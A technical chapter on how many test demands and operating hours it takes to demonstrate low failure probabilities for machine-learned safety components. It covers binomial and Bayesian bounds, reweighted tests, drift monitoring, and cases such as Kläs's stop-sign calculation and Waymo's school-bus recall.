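A threshold, a margin or a collision limit keeps failures within the required probability only if the designer's assumptions hold. Testing the finished component gives more direct evidence, because a tester can count failures without assuming anything about how the errors are distributed. However, smaller failure probabilities take more demands to demonstrate, and at the strictest limits no practical test is long enough.

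### A test without failures

If a component fails on each demand with probability *p*, independently of the other demands, it completes *n* demands without a failure with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To claim at confidence level CL that the failure probability is below *p*, a tester needs enough demands that a component exactly at the limit would pass with probability no greater than 1 − CL:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 1 − CL, so *n* ≥ ln(1 − CL) / ln(1 − *p*).

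| Limit | Demands at 95% confidence | Demands at 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.002 (stop signs) | 1,497 | 3,451 |
| 0.000475 (the blade's detector) | 6,306 | 14,540 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ (airport signs) | 14,978 | 34,536 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 299,572 | 690,773 |

For small *p*, the number of demands needed for 95% confidence is close to 3/*p*. A limit ten times stricter needs ten times as many demands, whereas raising the confidence level from 95% to 99.9% multiplies the number by only 2.3.

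Components that meet the limit often fail this test. With 14,978 demands, a component whose true failure probability is half the limit passes 22% of the time, and one at a tenth of the limit passes 74% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, a component must have a failure probability of about 1/58 of the limit. A developer therefore needs either a large design margin or a longer test that tolerates some failures.

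### When failures occur

If *k* failures occur in *n* demands, the upper bound *u* on the failure probability is the solution of

Σ C(*n*, *i*) · *u*ⁱ · (1 − *u*)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 1 − CL, summed from *i* = 0 to *k*.

The left side is the probability that a component with failure probability *u* fails *k* times or fewer. With *k* = 0, the equation reduces to the formula for a failure-free test. For the airport limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴ at 95% confidence, it gives these test sizes:

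| Failures allowed | Demands needed | Chance that a component at half the limit passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 14,978 | 22% |
| 1 | about 23,700 | 31% |
| 3 | about 38,800 | 46% |
| 10 | about 84,800 | 77% |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. Someone who plans the shortest test but extends it to 23,700 demands if one failure occurs would have a 7.6% chance of passing a component whose failure probability is exactly at the limit. The actual confidence level would then be 92.4%, and further extensions would lower it again.

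### Failure-free hours

For a function in continuous use, the tester counts hours. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the probability of none in *t* hours is e^(−λ*t*), so showing with 95% confidence that the rate is no higher than λ takes about 3/λ hours without a dangerous failure.

Braband and Schäbe consider whether operating experience could replace the analysis of a learned model. They quote 3 × 10⁶ failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 3 × 10⁸ for SIL 4, citing a 2018 paper by Braband and colleagues. The two figures do not follow from the same rule:

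| Level | 3/λ at the lenient end of the range | 3/λ at the strict end | Hours quoted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 3 × 10⁵ | 3 × 10⁶ | 3 × 10⁶ |
| SIL 4 | 3 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10⁹ | 3 × 10⁸ |

The SIL 1 figure corresponds to a failure rate of 10⁻⁶ per hour, the strict end of that level, while the SIL 4 figure corresponds to 10⁻⁸, the lenient end. To show only that a function is within SIL 1, 3 × 10⁵ hours are enough. Annex D of IEC 61508-7 covers required operating history, and its figures are worth checking in the same way. Dividing 3 by the hours given for 95% confidence gives the failure rate that those hours demonstrate.

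A hundred machines running around the clock accumulate 3 × 10⁵ hours in about four months, but need over three years to reach 3 × 10⁶. Even 10,000 machines would need more than three years to reach 3 × 10⁸ hours. Braband and Schäbe report that such totals are hard to reach in practice and conclude that an assessor also has to analyse the model.

Operating hours from different machines can be added together only if all the machines run the same version in similar surroundings. Someone also has to notice the failures. If a detector misses a person who then walks away unharmed, the machine's log may not record the miss, and the hour counts as failure-free. Hours in which nobody approaches the blade provide no evidence about how often the detector misses people.

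### Pai's 26,393 images

Pai calculates the size of a test from the margin between the airport network's permitted miss rates, 0.124 in use and 0.1 in the test. Pai halves this margin of 0.024 for safety, to a tolerance ε of 0.012, and applies *Hoeffding's inequality*. For *n* independent images, it states that

P(measured and true rates differ by more than ε) ≤ 2e^(−2*n*ε²).

Setting the right side to δ and solving for *n* gives

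*n* ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²).

With δ = 0.001, the result is 7.60 / 0.000288, or 26,393 images. Pai chose δ to match the order of magnitude of the safety objective, 10⁻³ per flight hour. Matching the two has no statistical basis, because δ describes the reliability of the test and the objective describes the aircraft.

Pai acknowledges that the number is pessimistic. Hoeffding's inequality holds for any quantity with known limits, whatever its distribution, so it has to allow for the most variable case, a miss rate of 0.5. Results vary much less at a miss rate of 0.1, so a normal approximation needs only about 6,800 images for the same tolerance and δ. If the only aim is to rule out a true rate above 0.124 with 99.9% confidence, about 1,800 images would be enough, provided the measured miss rate is at most 0.1.

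The inequality is poorly suited to small failure probabilities. Using it to measure a failure rate to within 2 × 10⁻⁴ at δ = 0.001 would take 95 million demands, whereas showing that the rate is below 2 × 10⁻⁴ with 99.9% confidence takes 34,536 demands without a failure. Testing on 26,393 images also does not show that the component meets its limit for whole signs, because consecutive images tend to fail together.

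### What the count assumes

All these formulas require the test inputs to occur with the same frequencies as in use. The technical report from the Bureau of Indian Standards recommends starting from the hazard analysis and checking that the data include every safety-relevant scenario, cover the reasonable variations of each one, and contain enough examples of each. It adds that the size of a test database for detecting people should follow from the target failure rate and the confidence level. These checks reveal missing scenarios but do not show that the scenarios occur in the right proportions.

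The demands must also be independent, and the test needs a correct record of what the right output was.

Testers must use data that had no influence on the model. This excludes the training data and any data used to choose between candidates. If a developer tests 100 networks on the same images and keeps the best, its score is partly luck. Testers can allow for this by dividing δ in Hoeffding's inequality by the number of candidates, which raises Pai's test from 26,393 images to about 42,400. Reusing a test set after every round of retraining has the same effect, but few developers count the rounds.

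Finally, the model must stay fixed. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that running the repaired program for a long time without a failure seems to be the only way to gain confidence in it. This concern is greater for a network, because retraining can change its output for any image, including those it used to get right.

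Testing and repairing also becomes less productive over time. Littlewood and Strigini analysed failures of a command and control system whose developers repaired each fault as it appeared. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total test time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. Faults that cause frequent failures appear first, so the remaining faults cause failures only rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of execution.

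### Tests with extra dangerous cases

The Bureau of Indian Standards text suggests testing with extra cases that are rare and dangerous. The results of such a test need the same kind of reweighting as those of the test with extra partly hidden stop signs.

Let *Q*(*x*) be the probability of input *x* in the test, with Pr(*x*) and *w*(*x*) as in the definition of the failure probability. The estimate from *n* test inputs is

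P(failure) ≈ (1/*n*) Σ *w*(*x*) · Pr(*x*) / *Q*(*x*).

A case that is 50 times as common in the test as in use gets a weight of 1/50 in the estimate of the failure probability. The test must include every kind of input on which the component could fail, because weighting cannot correct for cases that never appear.

Suppose people crouch in 1% of approaches to the blade. A tester records 10,000 approaches with someone crouching and 10,000 without. The detector misses 200 of the crouching people and nobody else.

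| Calculation | Result |
|---|---|
| Raw failure rate | 200 / 20,000 = 0.01 |
| Reweighted estimate | 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002 |
| Limit | 0.000475 |

The raw rate is 21 times the limit, but the reweighted estimate is less than half of it. This estimate does not yet demonstrate that the detector meets the limit. If each group gets a bound at 97.5% confidence, both bounds hold together with at least 95% confidence. The bounds are 0.00037 for ordinary approaches and 0.023 for crouching ones, which gives

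0.99 × 0.00037 + 0.01 × 0.023 ≈ 0.0006.

The combined bound is over the limit, mainly because of the ordinary approaches, even though the detector missed none of them. A single miss among them would have counted as much as 99 misses of crouching people. If the detector were tested on 20,000 ordinary approaches and still missed none, the combined bound would fall to 0.00041 and the detector would pass.

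Simple random sampling would have done about as well for the overall figure. In 20,000 random approaches, a detector like this one would miss about four people, and four failures give a bound of 0.00046. But only about 200 of those approaches would include someone crouching, which is too few to measure the 2% miss rate for crouching people precisely. Oversampling is most useful for limits on subgroups and for finding weaknesses.

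The weights also need evidence. If the 1% comes from 20 crouching people in 2,000 observed approaches, the 95% upper confidence bound on that share is about 1.5%. If the true share were 3%, the crouching cases alone would contribute 0.0006 to the failure probability, and the detector would exceed its limit.

If a test is weighted by risk, so that it includes each input in proportion to its probability multiplied by the severity of a failure, the raw failure rate is proportional to the expected harm per demand. An engineer could use this rate to compare two detectors, but not to check either against a required failure probability.

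### Rates near 10⁻⁹ per hour

Demonstrating a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour at 95% confidence takes 3 × 10⁹ failure-free hours, or 342 years with a thousand copies running continuously. Littlewood and Strigini do not regard the requirement as unreasonable, because by the estimate they cite, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a one in ten chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

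They use Bayesian statistics to calculate how little a feasible test can show. For an observer who starts with no useful knowledge of the failure rate and sees *t*₀ hours without a failure,

P(no failure in the next *t* hours) = *t*₀ / (*t*₀ + *t*).

After 1,000 failure-free hours, the probability of another ten failure-free hours is 99%, but the probability of another 1,000 is only 50%. A 50% chance of 10⁹ further failure-free hours requires having already observed 10⁹ failure-free hours, or about 114,000 years.

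The formula can include prior knowledge by adding *b* hours to *t*₀, as if the observer had already watched the system for that long. Littlewood and Strigini describe an engineer who wants a system to have an even chance of surviving 10⁶ hours but can test it for only 1,000. In this version of the formula, *b* must be 999,000, so the engineer has to believe almost the whole claim before the test begins.

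They then ask where such a strong belief could come from. A good record with the same development method helps only a little. If a method has succeeded in all *n* earlier projects, the estimated chance that it succeeds again is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten successes, the estimated chance of failure is still 8%. A mathematical proof applies to a description of the system and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Combining several kinds of evidence raises confidence, but not by the several orders of magnitude required.

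In the same year, Butler and Finelli published *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, which Ladkin (2005) lists in a bibliography along with Littlewood and Strigini's paper. According to Daniels and Tudor, IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing when validating SIL 4 software, but also describes ultra-high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate with these techniques.

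Statistical testing can still work for most learned components despite these limits. Testing the detector at the blade takes thousands of demands, which a developer can collect. Testing becomes a problem when a designer gives a component a failure limit such as 10⁻⁸ per hour with no other protection.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

A Bayesian calculation normally requires a complete prior distribution, and few engineers can justify one. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) considers an expert who can support only a limited claim. This work led to *conservative Bayesian inference*, which takes the worst result over all priors that fit the expert's beliefs. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) explains that this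 prevents dangerously optimistic claims.

Suppose earlier evidence justifies 90% confidence that a component's failure probability is at most 10⁻⁵, and nothing more. Before any test, the worst case is that the remaining 10% of belief is on the component always failing, so the probability of failure on the next demand could be 0.1. One successful demand rules out a component that always fails. After 10,000 demands without a failure, the worst-case prior puts 90% of the belief at exactly 10⁻⁵ and 10% at about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. This second value is high enough to matter, yet a component with that failure probability would still have had a fair chance of passing the test.

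| Prior confidence in 10⁻⁵ | Worst-case failure probability before the test | After 10,000 failure-free demands |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.5 | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 90% | 0.1 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 99% | 0.01 | 1.04 × 10⁻⁵ |

An observer without prior evidence would arrive at about 10⁻⁴ after the same test, so the prior belief improves the result by a factor of three to ten. The worst-case result never falls below 10⁻⁵, however long the test runs, because the expert claimed nothing better. The method makes efficient use of the expert's prior claim but does not provide evidence for it.

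These figures apply only to the next demand. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* derives worst-case probabilities of operating without failure for a whole future period, which operators usually need to know. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) extends the method to tests that may not be independent.

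Some of the strongest results in this field rely on prior confidence that the software has no faults. If there is a 50% chance that a program is perfect, there is at least a 50% chance that it never fails, however long it runs. That argument may suit a small protection program, but not a person detector whose developer knows that it misses some people.

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes two newer uses. One supports claims about a new software version with evidence from the old version and an argument that the change was an improvement. This could save a developer from restarting the count after retraining, but for a network the improvement needs evidence, since a retrained network can perform better on average and still make new errors.

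The other use, "confidence bootstrapping", is for self-driving cars. The operator extends deployment in stages, and each failure-free stage supports a claim about the next. This limits early exposure, but the risk of failure accumulates over the stages. Under Littlewood and Strigini's formula, a stage that adds 1% to the total running time has about a 99% chance of being failure-free. After about 70 such stages the running time has doubled, and the chance that all of them were failure-free is 50%, the same as for a single stage that doubles the running time.

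### Simulating rare failures

Simulation can produce dangerous situations that are too rare or too risky to arrange on a real site. But simple random simulation still needs about as many runs as a real test. If the failure probability is 10⁻⁹ per run, a developer would need about 10¹⁰ runs to see ten failures.

*Multilevel splitting* reduces the number by dividing a rare event into a chain of less rare ones:

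1. The developer simulates 1,000 random situations and measures how close each comes to a failure, for example by the smallest distance between a vehicle and a pedestrian.
2. The closest 10% set the first level.
3. The developer generates 1,000 new situations by varying those, keeping only variations that are at least as close, and again takes the closest 10%.
4. The process repeats until some of the situations are failures.

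With nine levels, each reached with probability 0.1, the estimated failure probability is 0.1⁹ = 10⁻⁹, based on about 9,000 retained situations. The developer has to run more than 9,000 simulations because some variations fall short of the level.

The method needs a measure that changes gradually as a failure approaches. If a detector works perfectly except on one particular jacket pattern, there are no near misses to guide the search towards that pattern, and the search can overlook it. The simulation must also generate conditions, including rare combinations, with the right probabilities.

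At very low failure rates, uncertainty about the simulator matters more than the calculated rate. For example, a one in 1,000 chance that the simulator omits a condition that causes failures at 10⁻⁶ per hour contributes 10⁻⁹ per hour on average, which is the entire limit. Under the Bureau of Indian Standards text, developers should show that a simulator suits its purpose, can reveal the relevant faults, is correctly implemented and reproduces real measurements. These checks can support using simulation to compare designs or find weaknesses, but they are unlikely to support a claim of 10⁻⁹ per hour by themselves.

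### Estimates built from an operational profile

An *operational profile* describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. Dong, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, combine such a profile with tests of how a classifier responds to small changes in its inputs. They illustrate the method with points in a square that belong to one of two classes:

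1. They divide the square into 62,500 cells, each smaller than the shortest distance between known points of different classes, so that all points in a cell should have the same correct answer.
2. They estimate from collected data how often an input falls in each cell.
3. They draw random points in each cell and count how many the classifier gets wrong.
4. They multiply each cell's error rate by its frequency and add up the results.

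The last step again sums over subgroups, which are now very small. The method lets a developer test many new inputs around each labelled example without paying anyone to label them. Images have far too many possible cells, so Dong and colleagues compress each image to a few numbers, estimate the frequencies in that compressed space, and test a sample of cells.

| Data | Error rate on the ordinary test set | Estimated failure probability |
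|---|---|---|
| Points, main example | 0.0180 | 0.0049 |
| Points, sparse data | 0.0800 | 0.0083 |
| Points, dense data | 0.0079 | 0.0052 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.0235 | 0.0005 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 0.0854 | 0.3152 |

If a test set represents the conditions of use, its error rate is already an unbiased estimate of the failure probability, so these differences need an explanation. Dong and colleagues attribute the lower figures for the points to classifiers that tolerate small changes well. Another likely cause is that they label cells containing no data by a majority vote of the classifier's own outputs, so a cell in which the classifier is consistently wrong counts as correct. This would explain why the gap is largest for the sparse data, which leave the most cells empty. They acknowledge that the vote is a strong assumption if the classifier performs very badly in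 some regions.

The image results have different problems. The digit estimate uses 70,000 cells, as many as there are images in MNIST, and the network was trained on 60,000 of those images. For the photographs, the random changes within a cell may include noise that no camera would produce, which would make the estimate too high.

The uncertainty that Dong and colleagues state also needs checking. For their main example, they give a variance of 0.000004 and a 97.5% upper bound of 0.004899. Their formula adds 1.96 standard deviations to the estimate, which gives 0.0088 if 0.000004 is the variance. The printed bound is right only if 0.000004 is the standard deviation.

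The same cell method can produce extremely small error probabilities. Multilevel splitting gave a probability of 5.85 × 10⁻¹⁹ that random changes to one image of a handwritten digit would cause an error. The estimate for the same network over the whole collection of images was about 5 × 10⁻⁴. A safety case should never quote the single-image figure as a failure probability in use.

Dong and colleagues also tried the method on two robots. The first was a simulated underwater vehicle that had to recognise six objects, including a pipe and its own docking cage. *Adversarial training*, which adds deliberately disturbed images to the training data, reduced the estimated failure probability but lowered the detector's average precision on test images from 0.92 to 0.85. The second was a real wheeled robot that recognised five traffic signs. The same kind of training cut its detector's average precision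 from 0.99 to 0.80. Dong and colleagues concluded that too large a loss of accuracy can make a detector less reliable overall.

The robot studies show that developers can use the method to compare versions of a detector, but not that either robot is safe enough. For the underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues wanted to base the safety target on human divers' performance, but noted a lack of statistics on it.

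The best check of the method is a third case, a medical decision tree with 11 inputs that predicts the severity of COVID-19 in cancer patients. The estimate agreed with a direct count from 100,000 random samples. The frequencies and cells are much easier to determine for so few inputs than for camera images.

For a camera component, such a model is best used before the acceptance test. It can show which regions of the operating domain contribute most to the failure probability, and therefore where the developer should collect more data. Dong and colleagues also suggest using its results as prior knowledge in a Bayesian assessment. An assessor who accepts this suggestion should first compare the model's estimate with a count of failures on unseen data, because a prior that is ten times too optimistic would bias the final claim.

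## Adding out-of-scope use, label errors, run-time detection and drift

A test on 100,000 images of German stop signs estimates how often the component misses a sign in similar images. The estimate does not account for use outside Germany, wrong labels in the test data, or misses that the component flags in time. Kläs and colleagues add a term for each of these to their stop-sign claim, which limits misses without a warning to 0.002 per image at a confidence level of 0.9999.

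### The stop-sign calculation

If nobody uses the component outside its operating domain and the test data are perfect, the binomial bound alone determines whether the component meets the requirement. It passes with fewer than 149 misses in 100,000 images.

In practice, some use falls outside the domain. A driver leaves Germany, the authorities redesign the sign, or new kinds of buildings and vehicles change the street scene. Let *o* be the share of such out-of-scope use and *f* the miss probability inside the domain. Nobody can test a representative sample of everything outside the domain, so Kläs and colleagues assume that the component always fails there:

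P(miss) ≤ (1 − *o*) · *f* + *o*.

They put *o* at 0.0005, an estimate that would come from past vehicle locations, recorded images, how often signs change and expert judgement. The test must then show that *f* is at most (0.002 − 0.0005) / 0.9995, or about 0.0015, which allows about 106 misses instead of 148. If *o* were 0.002, out-of-scope use would take up the whole limit and no test result could be good enough.

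Detecting failures at run time offsets some of this. Suppose an uncertainty estimator flags 85 of about 200 misses. The observed share is 0.425, but its lower confidence bound is 0.30, so the developer may claim only *d* = 0.30. The component can also detect some out-of-scope use. In the example, half of this use happens outside Germany, and checking the satellite position detects 99% of that half, so the detected share is *g* = 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.495.

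An unwarned miss can now happen in two ways. Inside the domain, the component misses the sign and the estimator fails to flag it. Outside the domain, the position check fails to notice. Adding the two gives

P(unwarned miss) ≤ (1 − *o*) · *f* · (1 − *d*) + *o* · (1 − *g*).

Setting the right side to 0.002 and solving for *f* gives the bound that the test has to demonstrate.

Label errors tighten the tested bound again. If an annotator and the component both overlook a half-hidden sign, the miss is counted as a correct answer. Kläs and colleagues assume the worst case, in which every wrong label hides a miss, and subtract the label error rate from the tested bound. With a rate of 0.001, the test alone allows at most 63 misses. The table gives their bounds. The numbers of misses, except the limits of 148 and 63, come from applying the binomial bound to their figures.

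| Terms included | Bound on *f* | Misses allowed | Bound with label errors | Misses allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test alone | 0.0020 | 148 | 0.0010 | 63 |
| Out-of-scope use | 0.0015 | about 106 | 0.0005 | about 25 |
| … and detected failures | 0.0021 | about 161 | 0.0011 | about 76 |
| … and the position check | 0.0025 | about 192 | 0.0015 | about 106 |

Wrong labels on one image in a thousand add more to the failure probability than anything else in the table. Rechecking the labels may therefore be a cheaper way to meet the requirement than improving the network.

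The 0.001 rate has to be the share of real stop-sign images that annotators labelled "no stop sign". The error rate across all road images could be far lower than this share. If one road image in a thousand shows a stop sign and annotators mislabel one image in a thousand, there are as many wrong labels as signs.

### Errors in the calculation and what they cost

Kläs and colleagues print the factor multiplying *f* as (1 − *o* − *d*) instead of (1 − *o*)(1 − *d*), which subtracts detected in-scope failures even during out-of-scope use. Here the difference is about 3 × 10⁻⁷ and changes the number of permitted misses by less than one. It would matter with larger values. If *o* were 0.1 and *d* were 0.8, the printed factor would be 0.10 instead of the correct 0.18.

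The figure of 200 misses, which is the number expected at a miss probability of 0.002, is also inconsistent with passing the test, because the limit is 161. A passing component has fewer misses from which to estimate the detection rate, so with the same 42.5% caught, the credit falls to about 0.28 and the limit to about 157.

Each bound holds with 0.9999 confidence, but the confidence guaranteed for several bounds together is lower. It is 0.9998 for *f* and *d*, and 0.9995 for all five quantities if the estimates of *o*, *g* and the label error rate are each as reliable. A guarantee of 0.9995 allows five times the permitted chance of error. *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) avoids this problem in a similar calculation by dividing the permitted chance of error between its two bounds. Doing the same for *f* and *d*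 means raising the confidence of each bound to 0.99995, which lowers the limit from about 161 misses to about 157.

An error in *o* would have a larger effect. Suppose a component just passes with a tested bound of 0.0015, but the true share of out-of-scope use is 0.001 instead of the estimated 0.0005. The bound on its miss probability is then 0.0025, which is 25% above the target. If an expert states a confidence of 0.9999 in an estimate of *o*, no statistical procedure supports that figure.

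The problem with the largest effect is how label errors combine with the detection credit. Kläs and colleagues subtract 0.001 from the final bound on *f*, which implicitly assumes that the estimator also flags 30% of the hidden misses. But they measured its performance on misses that the labels revealed, and they point out that images that are hard to label are often hard for the model too. Without credit for hidden misses, the bound with detection falls from 0.0011 to 0.0007, and the limit falls from about 76 misses to about 41. With the position check, the limit falls from about 106 to about 70.

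The tester can avoid several of these difficulties by running the network and the estimator together and counting only the unwarned misses. With *o* = 0.0005 and perfect labels, the component is allowed about 106 unwarned misses. Under the two-bound method, a component at the limit of 157 misses with 42.5% flagged has about 90. Counting unwarned misses directly is simpler and more lenient because it needs one statistical bound instead of two.

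### Why learned out-of-scope detectors get no credit

Kläs and colleagues give credit for the satellite position but not for a network that detects unfamiliar images. Such a network is trained only on in-scope images. Its developer can measure its false-alarm rate on those images and compare the network with other detectors on a chosen set of unusual images. Neither result gives the share of real out-of-scope inputs that the network will catch, because nobody has a representative sample of them.

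Suppose a detector catches 95% of snow scenes and 20% of redesigned signs. If four in five out-of-scope images show snow and the rest show redesigned signs, it catches 80% of all out-of-scope images. If only one in five shows snow, it catches 35%. The developer does not know the mix, and the list of conditions is incomplete. The position check is different because vehicle records show how often cars leave Germany, and engineers know how well satellite positioning works.

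Kläs and colleagues still recommend learned detectors as a last line of defence against conditions everyone overlooked. The technical report from the Bureau of Indian Standards also supports using them, because simple limits on each input are unlikely to reveal gaps in the training data when an input has many dimensions. It also warns that classifiers often fail silently, giving a wrong but confident answer. If a developer knows of a common out-of-scope condition, it is better to collect images of it, add it to the operating domain and test there.

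### Drift and updates

Out-of-scope use tends to grow as conditions of use diverge from those in the test data, so Kläs and colleagues make *o* a function of time, which means the claim is valid only for a limited period. If a test demonstrated a miss probability of 0.0013 and *o* rises from 0.0005 by 0.0001 a year, the total reaches 0.002 after two years.

Conditions can also change inside the domain. The Bureau of Indian Standards text distinguishes two kinds of drift, and both alter the sum that defines the failure probability. *Data drift* changes how often each input occurs, for example because of a new season or a replacement sensor with a different bias voltage. *Concept drift* changes the correct answer for an input. Suppose a model uses distance measurements to decide whether an operator is too close to a machine. If the factory speeds up the machine, a distance that used to be safe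 becomes unsafe, although the measurements look the same.

Many input changes do no harm. For example, if the factory with the person detector moves work from the night shift to the day shift, the images change noticeably but the miss rate falls. Podkopaev and Ramdas therefore argue that an alarm should respond to a rise in the error rate, not to every input change.

A model update has a more direct effect, because the old test result applies to a component that is no longer in the car. The Bureau of Indian Standards text calls updating software a significant undertaking where functional safety is involved, and asks developers to plan the procedure from the earliest stages of design. They have to decide when an update can safely take place and how the system will detect a failed update. Retraining to correct for drift therefore creates a new risk, and the developer has to test again.

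### A rule for deciding that the target no longer holds

An obvious way to watch for drift is to repeat a statistical test every week. But a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm, applied to fresh data each week for a year, has a 93% chance of raising at least one. Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, give a rule that allows checking after every demand:

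1. The monitor starts with a score of 1.
2. After each demand, it multiplies the score by 1 + λ(*z* − ε), where *z* is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success, ε is the permitted failure probability, and λ is a sensitivity between 0 and 1/ε.
3. It raises an alarm when the score reaches 1/δ.

As long as the failure probability stays at or below ε, the score does not rise on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ.

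Suppose the stop-sign requirement allows an unwarned miss on 0.002 of approaches, and the operator accepts a 1% chance of a false alarm. With λ = 1, each miss multiplies the score by 1.998, each success multiplies it by 0.998, and the alarm sounds at 100. After 1,000 approaches with 10 misses, the score is 1.998¹⁰ × 0.998⁹⁹⁰ ≈ 140, so the operator should conclude that the system no longer meets the requirement. With nine misses, the score would be about 70 and monitoring would continue.

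| Approaches so far | Misses expected at the limit | Misses that raise the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2 | 10 |
| 2,000 | 4 | 13 |
| 5,000 | 10 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 20 | 36 |

If the miss probability is 0.01 from the start, the monitor takes roughly 1,000 approaches to raise an alarm. At 0.004, twice the limit, it takes roughly 6,000. The absence of an alarm is therefore weak evidence of safety, because the monitor can record nine misses in 1,000 approaches, 4.5 times the permitted rate, without raising one.

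The count has to use approaches and not images, because seven consecutive images of one hidden sign would be enough to raise the alarm.

A long good record also delays the alarm. After 10,000 approaches with 10 misses, half the permitted rate, the score is about 0.000002. If the miss probability then jumps to 0.01, the alarm takes about 3,600 approaches instead of 1,000. Timans and colleagues shorten the delay by using only recent data, but this causes more false alarms. Restarting the score every quarter is simpler, but the 1% chance of a false alarm then applies to each quarter.

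All of this requires someone to find out which signs the component missed. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the manual labelling by having a second model label most of the data. The method calculates the error rate from these machine-made labels, then corrects it by the average difference between true and machine-made labels on a small sample that people have checked.

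In one experiment, a classifier received images with gradually increasing noise. At each step, the monitor saw one image with a true label and 15 without. The average error rate since the start passed its limit at step 600. The monitor raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with about step 800 for a monitor that used only the true labels. A monitor without any true labels never raised an alarm. The improvement is useful but modest, and the experiment allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for a machine that has to stop at every alarm. An average since the start also responds late, because early good results offset recent bad ones.

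### An update to a driverless fleet

In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis began to drive past stopped school buses. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the behaviour to a software release dated 20 August, which changed how the cars predict other road users' intentions. A car would stop for a bus with flashing lights, then drive on because its software determined that it was blocking the bus. The rule against blocking buses predated the release, but it caused this behaviour only in combination with the new predictions. Both the old and new software could have passed a test of how well the cars recognise school buses.

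Waymo found the earliest known case, on 22 September, through field monitoring. Its engineers identified the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events, and the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

The update did not end the incidents. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), a letter from the school district in Austin, Texas, reports 19 violations by 20 November, or 1.5 a week. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports a total of 24 by mid-January. These counts cannot show whether the update helped. Only five violations were added in about eight weeks, but if holidays took up three of those weeks, the old rate would have produced 7.5 on average, and five or fewer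 would still occur by chance 24% of the time.

In one of the later cases, the fallback was a remote human assistant. On 12 January 2026, a car stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent the assistant a query about whether the bus had active signals. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by American accident investigators, records that the assistant wrongly answered "No" and the car drove past. The stop-sign calculation would have given credit for this query, but it should count only the warnings that lead to a safe outcome. If the fallback worked two times in three, *d* would fall from 0.30 to 0.20 and the tested bound from 0.0021 to 0.0019.

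In November 2026, NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the update was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026), Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March, and the regulator keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

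Outsiders also lack the denominator of the rate, the number of school bus encounters. NHTSA put the fleet's driving at about two million miles a week in 2025, but most of those miles involve no school bus. Waymo's safety chief gave a more relevant figure, "thousands of school bus encounters weekly" across the country, in a statement quoted by Education Week (2026). If that means 5,000, Austin's 1.5 violations a week amount to at least 0.0003 per encounter nationally, since other cities may have had violations too.

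With the same guess and a limit of one violation in 10,000 encounters, the monitoring rule (λ = 2, δ = 0.01) would take about seven weeks to raise an alarm at 1.5 violations a week. Waymo's Field Safety Committee decided to deploy a fix within six weeks of the first known case, once engineers had traced the cause. A single recording can reveal a systematic fault long before the count becomes significant, so an operator should investigate every unwarned failure and use the count to decide when to withdraw the claim.

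## What a demonstrated failure probability says about an integrity level

Suppose a fuel depot uses a camera and a neural network to recognise a fire and shut off the pumps. The developer runs the network on 598 recordings of different fires, sampled to match those that could break out at the depot, and it recognises all of them. This shows with 95% confidence that the network misses fewer than 1 fire in 200. A failure probability below 0.005 is in the SIL 2 range for rare demands, so the developer advertises the network as "a SIL 2 component".

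Even a perfect test would not justify that claim. SIL 2 consists of a target failure measure and requirements against systematic faults. The test provides evidence for part of the target, but very little evidence that the network meets the requirements against systematic faults. It is harder to say how a network could meet those requirements, and engineers and standards committees have given several different answers.

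### What the test covers

The target failure measure applies to the whole safety function, whose PFD must be below 0.01 for SIL 2. If the network accounts for half of that, 0.005 remains for the camera, the computer and the contactors that stop the pumps. The recordings provide no evidence about these parts. For example, a test on recorded images doesn't operate the contactors, so it can't show how often they stick.

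The SIL 2 range also applies only if fires occur at most once a year. If a person detector at the hand-fed blade had the same failure probability and people approached the blade ten times an hour, it could miss someone 0.05 times an hour, which is 5,000 times the highest rate permitted for SIL 1.

| What a SIL 2 function needs | What the test on 598 fires shows |
|---|---|
| Few enough misses by the network | Fewer than 1 in 200, at 95% confidence |
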